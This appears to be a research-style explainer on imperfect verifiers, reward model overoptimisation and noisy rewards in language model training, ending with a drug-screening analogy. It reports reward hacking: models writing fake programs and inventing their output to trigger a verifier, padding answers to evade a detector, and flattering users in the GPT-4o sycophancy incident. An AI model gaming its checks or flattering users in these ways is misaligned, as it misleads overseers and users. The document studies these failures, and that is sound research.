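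When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N accuracy can decline only if the ROC curve is not concave. This happens when answers with the very highest scores are less likely to be correct than those with slightly lower scores. Yano and colleagues often found that scores vary more among wrong answers than among right ones, which can have this effect. If the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed, this wider spread makes the ROC curve's slope zero at the origin, so accuracy falls towards zero as N grows.

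### Checking the same answer again

If a verifier's errors were independent across repeated checks, a few checks would almost remove the ceiling on accuracy. Suppose an answer must pass three independent checks, each of which accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The false positive rate falls to 0.05³, or 0.000125, while the true positive rate falls only to 0.73. If 2% of sampled answers are correct, the ceiling rises from 27% to 99%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) assumes this independence when it uses three checks by the same model to assess each chain of reasoning.

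A wrong answer that passes one check is likely to pass another. Iyengar used data from eight language models that had judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

Taking a majority vote among judges can therefore lower precision. Let T_k be the probability that a majority of k checks accepts a correct answer, and F_k the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Iyengar proves that k checks give a lower ceiling than one check exactly when

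F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1,

that is, when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers pass three checks out of four, and the rest pass only one in 20. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority of very many checks accepts 60%. If the judges always accept nine-tenths of correct answers and never accept the others, voting doesn't change the true positive rate. With p = 0.4, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

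Voting can still help when it increases false acceptances, as long as it increases true acceptances by more. If each correct answer instead passes 60% of checks, a majority vote over many checks accepts every correct answer, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

On MATH-500, voting barely changed the success rate. Replacing one check with a majority vote of nine, each by a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Voting lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems but barely changed its average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine checks reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, which raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples.

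Using judges from different developers doesn't guarantee independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation).

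For nine judges this gives 2.2 effective votes, and with that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independence predicts fewer than one such item. Some of these may not be real errors, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the panel also had only about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

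When a verifier misses errors at random, rejecting a proof after any single objection works better than taking a majority vote. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw in a proof. A majority vote of five independent checks will usually accept the proof, but there is an 83% chance that at least one check notices the flaw. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting hardly improved proof checking, while rejecting a proof after any single objection did.

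Their best method also examined the proof in progressively smaller pieces. With the model GPT-5-mini, it reduced the share of wrong proofs accepted from about 34% to 18%, and the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 85%. At p = 0.2, those rates would raise the ceiling from 40% to 54%. The loss of correct proofs may be smaller than it appears, because a manual review of 20 rejected proofs that had been labelled correct found critical errors in ten.

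*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a similar rule, accepting a proof only if every run accepts it, and notes that each additional run can only increase the number of rejections. The rule therefore rejects correct proofs along with wrong ones. It also cannot remove systematic errors. If one wrong answer in a hundred passes every time, repeating the check cannot raise the ceiling above 67% on a task with p = 0.02, even if the verifier accepts every correct answer.

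## What happens when a model is trained against a learned reward?

Many tasks, such as summarising a text or giving advice, have no known answer to check against. Developers therefore train a reward model on people's preferences, then train a language model to get high scores from it. The language model's outputs usually improve at first, but they often get worse later while the score keeps rising. The amount of preference data also limits how much the outputs can improve.

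### From preferences to a reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two summaries. Their reward model gives each summary a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts which summary people will choose:

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

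When two summaries have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that people will choose either one. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring summary's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the choice people made. This penalises a confident wrong prediction far more than a hesitant one. If the model gives the rejected summary a lead of 3, the penalty is 3.05, compared with 0.05 if it gives that lead to the chosen one.

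A language model then writes summaries, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The full reward for a summary y is

r(y) − β·log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) ),

where β sets the strength of a penalty on KL divergence. The penalty discourages summaries unlike those that the reward model saw in training. With this method, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries achieved 43%.

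People's choices contain random errors. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of the comparisons they checked. But any errors the reward model learns from these choices become systematic, so reducing them takes more comparisons rather than scoring the same output repeatedly.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that people liked the summaries better after light optimisation against the reward model, but liked them less as the optimisation grew stronger. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

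### Measuring the rise and fall

Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality and label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold score. The labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold score, so they contained no random errors, and the small models' mistakes were all systematic.

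The gold score rose and then fell, and a simple formula described each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let α and β be constants fitted separately for each method and reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). Then

best-of-N: gain = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d·(α − β·log d).

Under the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The gain therefore falls very gradually as N increases. If it peaks at N = 100, it does not return to zero until N is about 5 million. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

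Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. If α stays the same, halving β doubles the peak gain from best-of-N. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even the larger reward models did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference, but four times as much new data helped substantially.

A stronger language model did not exploit the reward model any faster. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much stronger models.

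Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

Similar curves appear when a language model is trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

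In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge medical answers against a written list of criteria. The reward was the share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model from another developer scored the trained model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

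A constant bias in either judge could not have made the two scores move in opposite directions. The stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers did, but Yang and colleagues also found that the answers had become more uniform and template-like. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. This suggests that the fall was partly due to using fixed criteria, which the model could learn to exploit.

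### How much improvement the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit that depends on both optimisation pressure and the number of comparisons. They imagine a large collection of possible responses, whose true qualities are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs of responses without knowing their quality, and labels show which response in each pair is better. The optimised model may use these labels in any way, but its KL divergence from the starting model cannot exceed K. Its expected gain in true quality is then at most

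s·√( 2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) ).

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M, and the smaller of the two applies.

The limit from K uses a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new model is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old model. Let f be t × (quality − average quality), where t is any positive number. The starting model chooses without information about quality, so the quality of its choice follows the original bell curve, and the logarithm comes to t²s²/2. Therefore

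t × gain ≤ K + t²s²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/s, which gives the tightest result, yields gain ≤ s·√(2K).

The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. On average, at most 2pM of these are relevant to a new prompt. Choosing any other response gives an expected gain of zero, because the labels contain no information about it. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, where Z is how far the best relevant response in the comparisons exceeds average quality, or zero if none does.

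To limit Z, note that e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (quality − average quality)) over the relevant responses in the comparisons. Its average is therefore at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²s²/2). Since t times the average of Z is never more than the logarithm of the average of e^(tZ),

t × gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²s²/2.

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same steps complete the proof.

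The table shows the limit from M, in standard deviations of true quality.

| Comparisons M | p = 1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 1.48 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 2.47 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 3.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 3.90 |

If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%. The same increase matters much more when few responses are relevant.

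The limit from K is close to what best-of-N achieves. For N = 1,000, K is 5.9 nats and the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, while choosing the best of 1,000 responses with a perfect evaluator gains 3.24. At this value of K, the limits from K and M are equal at about 184 comparisons if p = 1, and at about 184,000 if p = 0.001. With fewer comparisons, the limit from M is lower.

Actual gains can also come fairly close to the limit set by M. A thousand comparisons are enough to compare every pair of 44 responses, which ranks them completely. If p = 1, the best of the 44 is on average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with a limit of 3.90. With a million comparisons, the same method ranks 1,414 responses and gains about 3.3, compared with a limit of 5.39. Aouad and colleagues proved that, as K and pM grow, the ratio of the limit to the achievable gain falls to at most about √2.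 This also holds if the labels contain random errors, although it may take more comparisons.

The theorem predicts that quality will plateau rather than fall. If a reward model scored each response at its expected quality given the labels, the average score of the chosen responses would equal their average quality, so optimising harder for the score could not reduce expected quality. Limited data alone therefore explains why gains stop, but quality declines only if the reward model also scores too highly some of the responses for which it has little data.

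### Testing the limit

Aouad and colleagues tested how the achievable gain grows with M. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used them to choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold score at any value of N, which is the score a developer could achieve by stopping at exactly the right point.

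The best gain rose linearly with √(log M). With error-free labels, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in best gain between reward models trained on different amounts of data. When random errors reversed about a third of the labels, it explained 95% to 96%. Formulas that made the gain proportional to M or √M fitted far worse.

But a formula using log M instead of √(log M) fitted almost as well, and for the smallest reward model the difference was not statistically significant. Both curves flatten similarly between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that extra data has rapidly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

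It also does not directly confirm the theory, which assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. All of the test answers were new, so under that assumption the reward models could not have done better than random choice. They did better because they had learned features of good answers that also applied to new ones. A reward model that generalises well could exceed the theoretical limit for a given number of labelled answers. The researchers also only selected or reweighted existing answers, and did not train a language model against the reward.

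### Is a decline inevitable?

A rise followed by a fall is only one of the four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues described, and they also analysed when each occurs. Let q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at position u in the ranking by proxy score, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. As N increases, the expected quality of the best-of-N output changes at the rate

∫ q′(u) · u^N · log(1/u) du, for u from 0 to 1,

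where q′(u) is the slope of q. The result is a weighted average of the slope, and the weight is greatest at u = e^(−1/N). This is the 37th percentile for N = 1, the 90th for N = 10 and the 99th for N = 100. At first, quality depends on how well the proxy ranks ordinary outputs, but later it depends only on the ranking near the top.

As N grows, best-of-N keeps improving if quality rises with the score throughout, but eventually declines if quality rises at first and then falls among the highest scores. Khalaf and colleagues produced such a decline by making a proxy equal to true quality except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. Quality falls and later recovers when the proxy scores ordinary outputs wrongly but gives excellent ones the highest scores.

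They state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, but this is guaranteed only if q turns at most once. If quality rises with the score up to the 90th percentile, falls steeply up to the 99.9th and then rises again, best-of-N can improve, decline and improve again as N grows. A developer who sees a peak therefore cannot be sure that it is the highest one.

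Quality can also stay flat while the score rises. Wahi reports that after an automatic search revised a prompt, the share of outputs whose reasoning satisfied an AI judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had made the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the outputs were no more precise in identifying defects than before.

Quality may fall without improving first, as it did in the legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward*. The reward was a hand-written formula that counted citations, legal terms and words, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Over the training run, the reward rose while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

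Almost all of that fall came from missing answers. The share of responses that gave an answer in the required form dropped from 90% to 10.9%. About 35 responses still did, and 66% of them were correct, compared with 56% before training, but that is too few to judge the model's legal ability reliably. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens (word fragments). The reward favoured longer responses, so they grew to fill the limit, and many may have been cut off before the answer. The model may also have learned to avoid answering, and a test with a higher length limit would distinguish the two explanations. The experiment shows that an immediate decline is possible, but it used one model and one training run, so it can't show whether such a decline is typical.

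### When people's feedback is wrong

Experiments with a gold model measure how well one model imitates another, not whether the gold model's preferences match what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they intended, and cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such judgments would give the deceptive behaviour a high score, and the experiment would record an improvement. Reward models may also share errors, in which case the gold model would miss some of the proxy's mistakes.

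OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, illustrates the problem. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

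A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove this systematic error. OpenAI believes the update's changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings may not have been the only cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI did not publish reward curves, so it is unclear whether the model improved before it got worse.

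The checks before release did not reveal the problem either. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and its other automatic tests generally looked good. A small user trial also seemed positive, but it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so it could share the reward's bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial had liked it.

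## Do errors in the reward lower the final result or only slow learning?

If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, drawing more answers from a fixed model cannot raise accuracy above the verifier's precision. Training can exceed this limit because the model improves from one round to the next. During training, random errors in the reward mostly slow learning, but systematic errors can stop or reverse it if the model finds a kind of wrong answer that the verifier reliably accepts.

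### Repeated rounds of selection

Suppose a model writes many answers, a verifier filters them, and the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by t/f, the verifier's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. With the earlier verifier (t = 0.9, f = 0.05), a model that starts at 20% accuracy reaches 82% after one round and 99% after two. A model that starts at 2% reaches 27%, then 87%, then 99%.

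This calculation assumes that errors are random, so every wrong answer has the same 5% chance of being accepted in every round. The table compares this verifier with two others that have the same error rates in the first round. In the middle column, 5% of the model's original wrong answers always pass and the rest never do, while false rejections remain random. In the last column, the verifier also rejects the same 10% of correct answers every time.

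| Rounds | All errors random | Same wrong answers always pass | All errors recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 80% | 82% |
| 10 | 100% | 64% | 82% |
| 20 | 100% | 38% | 82% |

After the first round, the only wrong answers left are the ones that always pass. If correct answers still fail a tenth of the time, their share of the answers gradually shrinks. If all errors recur, further rounds change nothing, and accuracy stays at the single-round ceiling.

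### The direction of learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used. Let w be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and let t and f be the average rewards for correct and wrong answers. The advantage formula divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by (t − f)/σ.

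Suppose a single parameter z sets the share of wrong answers, with w = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each update lowers z in proportion to w(1 − w) times that lead, because the model learns most when it produces both correct and wrong answers. A small change in z then changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. Multiplying these gives

rate of change of w = −η · (t − f)/σ · [w(1 − w)]²,

where η is the learning rate. If t is greater than f, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If the two are equal, it has no tendency to move, and if t is smaller than f, it rises towards one. With t greater than f, errors therefore affect how long learning takes but not where it ends. The model must get some answers right at the start, since nothing changes when w = 1.

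With a penalty on KL divergence, however, even random errors lower the final result. w settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller t − f leaves more wrong answers at that point.

Rad and colleagues tested the equation without such a penalty. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and checked its programs with unit tests. They then flipped some of the verdicts at random, independently for each program. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

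| t | f | t − f | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of t − f correctly predicted the direction of learning. Every noisy run was still behind the error-free one when training stopped, so the results do not show that noisy training eventually catches up.

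False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections at the same t − f. The equation can explain this by the difference in σ. At 12.8% accuracy, σ is about 0.19 with only false rejections (t = 0.3, f = 0) and 0.44 with only false acceptances (t = 1, f = 0.7), so learning should start more than twice as fast with false rejections. Rad and colleagues instead point to how quickly the last wrong answers disappear, but on that measure their theory favours the verifier that makes only false acceptances.

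### How much error can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training tolerates many random errors. They trained the model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks and scored it on 90 others, mainly by the share of unit tests its programs passed. In their main experiment, each time a task came up, they had a fixed chance of reversing every test result for the whole group of answers.

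Without noise, the model scored 0.890 late in training. Noise lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point on average at rates up to 20%, and by about 2 points at 30%. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a 2.9-point drop to a 1.8-point gain. The drop was clear at 40% noise, where the best first-attempt success rate fell from 81% to 76%.

Reversing whole groups is a mild form of noise. It reverses every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times its correct value. At 20% noise, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength. Errors in the results for individual answers can also scramble the ranking within a group. At a noise rate of 10%, reversing whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while flipping all the results for individual answers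 lowered it to 0.864 and flipping individual test results lowered it to 0.854.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and later fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge rose. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge was wrong more often when it accepted a result. This looks like overoptimisation against systematic errors, although each judge was used in only one training run and the researchers did not identify what the model had exploited.

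*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion. Earlier research had reported large improvements from training a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on supposedly incorrect reference answers. These were the model's own answers that a checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked them and found that at least 16% were correct, because either the problem had several valid answers or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

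With these removed, training on the remaining wrong references gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than training on correct ones. Training on the wrong references did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required box. The model became slightly more accurate with one attempt per problem, but with several attempts it solved fewer problems than before training, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of solutions it tried.

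Zhu and Kang also studied naturally occurring errors in a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372. Five models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not reliably close the gap.

The two studies disagree less at low error rates than their titles suggest. With 10% of references wrong, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points, well within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results. Wrong references also differ from reversed rewards, because reversal rewards every wrong answer, whereas a wrong reference rewards only wrong answers that match it. If half of all rewards are reversed at random, correct and wrong answers are rewarded equally often (t and f are both 0.5), so there is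 no useful signal. If half of the references are wrong and a third of wrong answers match them, t is still 0.5 but f is about 0.17. This may be why Zhu and Kang's models still learned something useful with half the references wrong.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

These results may differ because random errors average out during training, whereas a model can learn to reproduce errors tied to a question or a kind of answer. The rates t and f are averages, so they can hide such errors. Suppose the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer. For that kind f = 1, and t cannot exceed 1, so t − f is zero or negative. Training therefore does not tend to remove these answers, even if t − f is 0.85 over all answers. As other wrong answers disappear, this kind makes up a larger share of the wrong answers that remain, and the overall f rises.

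*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested random and systematic errors on the same task, which was adding and subtracting long decimal numbers. With an accurate verifier, two small models improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but made little difference to the final accuracy.

The main effect of systematic false rejections was also to delay learning. In one experiment with two models, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, while the other inserted repetitive words that got its answers past the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. A model can learn to avoid a false rejection if it has another way to give a correct answer.

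Systematic false acceptances had worse effects. When the verifier accepted any answer sufficiently close to the correct one, f rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then received the same reward, and learning stalled. Accepting answers on only one side of the correct value halved the range of accepted errors but led to worse results, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. A verifier's initial error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how much damage its errors will do.

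In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 86% with an accurate verifier, 64% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". Models could begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly, but they included "python" by writing something that resembled a program and making up its output.

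The equation alone does not predict this collapse. These verifiers accepted every correct answer, so t was 1 and t − f was zero for wrong answers that contained "python". But a model can become more accurate only by using a better method, and careful arithmetic earned a reward only when it succeeded, while writing "python" always earned one. Gupta and Joshi also describe a trigger that worked only half the time, which the model did not learn to exploit. That fits this explanation, because a method that succeeds more than half the time earns more than that trigger.

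Whether a model discovers an exploitable error depends partly on what it already tends to write. Egashira and colleagues found that errors did the most damage when the features that triggered them were common in the model's answers at the start of training and usually appeared in wrong answers. When such features were rare at first, they tended to disappear before the model could learn them. Chance also matters. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, training against a language-model judge collapsed in five of ten otherwise identical runs, mostly because the model had started submitting empty answers.

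### Wrong references and weak tests

Random errors do not always average out. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 maths problems, some with wrong reference answers. In one version, the wrong references were text the model was very unlikely to produce. In the other, they were the model's own current wrong answers, which the researchers replaced as training went on. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

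| Share of references that are wrong | Model cannot produce them | Model can produce them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

At 90%, the model ended up worse than before training when the references were answers it could produce, even though those references kept changing. When a question's reference is wrong, correct answers earn nothing, so t = 0. If some wrong answers match the reference, f is above zero and t − f is negative, whichever wrong answer the reference contains. Changing the reference prevents the model from learning one particular mistake, but training still rewards mistakes over correct answers. If no answer matches, t and f are both zero, and the question only wastes computing power.

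The model tolerated 50% wrong references better because learning carried over between questions. Early in training, its most common answer became more accurate on questions with wrong references as well as on those with correct ones. The harm also varied with the test. At 50%, the two versions differed by less than a point in mathematics, but by eight points on three benchmarks in other areas.

Errors that never change can also be nearly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 programming tasks. One set of runs based the reward on the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs every time. The other set used about 100 additional tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new tasks the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points. The 95% upper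 bound on the loss from using the original tests was 0.75 points. Two other small models gave similar results.

About half of the suspicious programs that the original tests rewarded were definitely wrong, so faulty additional tests cannot explain all of the inflation. The share of such programs did not grow over 400 training steps. The equation predicts this if the tests accept nearly all correct programs, because t − f is then close to zero for a wrong program that always passes. The wrong programs also showed no common trick, so the model had little to learn from them that would affect other tasks. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still find one.

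The difference between weak tests and wrong references helps reconcile Zhang's result with Zhu and Kang's. Both cause systematic errors, but weak tests usually still reward a correct program, so they don't give mistakes an advantage over correct answers. An incorrect reference query does, because it makes the verifier reject correct queries and often reward queries based on the same misunderstanding as the reference.

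This account explains why a weak judge can do more harm than a high rate of random errors, and why fixed errors sometimes do no harm, but not why some models tolerate noise so much better than others. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions and still raised one model's accuracy on a maths benchmark from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without noise. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, collapsed when they reversed only 30%. The average t − f was positive in both cases.

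Random errors have also caused much larger losses than Plesner and colleagues found. Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The experiments used a fixed amount of training and a penalty on KL divergence. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts a lower final result under those conditions, but not such large differences between models.

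### Improvement from random rewards

More puzzlingly, a model can improve even when its rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards make t equal to f, so the equation predicts no systematic change. The wrong references that Zhu and Kang identified cannot explain this result either, because a random reward does not depend on a reference.

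Only certain models improved, and only on certain tests. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on a 2025 competition. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, a different Qwen model gained only 0.6 points when t equalled f.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how much the probability of an answer can change in one step. Clipping can strengthen habits the model already has, and this model often solved problems by reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead treats clipping under random rewards mainly as a way of changing how varied the model's answers are, and reports experiments on training data that its authors believe the model had not seen. Gupta and Joshi add that the bias from clipping may be too small to act as a learning signal, and that stronger models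 from other families have also improved.

Another possible explanation is that the model had memorised many of the test problems, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 55% of them, compared with 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network that may retrieve memorised answers. However, it selects its test questions by assuming that any problem the model could solve only after the reward training had leaked into its earlier data, so the method partly assumes the conclusion.

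These studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so they do not establish the cause. Memorisation probably accounts for much of the gain on MATH-500, but not for gains on problems the model had never seen. Zhu and Kang trained the same Qwen model, so memorisation could have affected their MATH-500 results too. They also tested it on competition problems published after the model's last update, which it could not have memorised.

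## What does drug discovery show about screening more candidates?

Drug developers search large collections of molecules using tests that only partly predict which ones will help patients. In the second half of the twentieth century these searches became much faster, but the cost of each new drug kept rising. More recently, computer searches of billions of molecules have found stronger candidates than smaller searches did, but flaws in the scoring have also put some useless molecules at the very top of the rankings.

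### A chain of substitute tests

True quality in drug discovery is benefit to patients, but the clinical trials that measure it are too slow and expensive for more than a few candidates. Companies therefore start with cheap tests, such as measuring how strongly many thousands of molecules bind to a protein involved in a disease. They modify the molecules that bind best, test the results in cells and animals, and take a handful into clinical trials. They use each test to predict the result of the next, more expensive one.

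Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, treat each stage as a verifier with a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f. If a collection contains A candidates that would eventually win approval and U that would not, the ratio of good to bad candidates after three stages is

(A/U) × (t₁/f₁) × (t₂/f₂) × (t₃/f₃).

Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is good, and each stage passes half of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones. Each stage then improves the odds that a surviving candidate is good tenfold. After three stages, about one survivor in 100 is good, and seven-eighths of the good candidates have been rejected.

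These rates refer to eventual approval, but a company normally sees only whether a candidate passes the next test. A binding test may predict results in mice very well but fail to predict results in patients, if mice respond differently from people. The early stage then looks successful but does not increase the share of useful drugs.

The predictive validity of a test is the correlation between its results and benefit in patients. Scannell and Bosley define it for very large samples, where random errors have averaged out, and use "reliability" for the consistency of repeated measurements. Low predictive validity is therefore a systematic error. If a mouse disease differs from the human one, testing a drug on more mice gives a more precise estimate of its effect in mice but doesn't make that effect a better predictor of benefit in patients.

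### Correlation and throughput

In Scannell and Bosley's model, test results and patient benefit are jointly normal, as in the earlier correlation formula. The developer keeps every candidate whose test result is above a pass mark, and a candidate is good if its benefit to patients exceeds a second threshold. A stricter pass mark means screening more candidates for each one kept, so the pass mark also represents throughput.

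The table shows the model's precision, the share of selected candidates that are good, for a collection in which one candidate in 100,000 is good.

| Predictive validity | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 | Best 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.006% | 0.008% |
| 0.2 | 0.020% | 0.030% | 0.042% |
| 0.5 | 0.45% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
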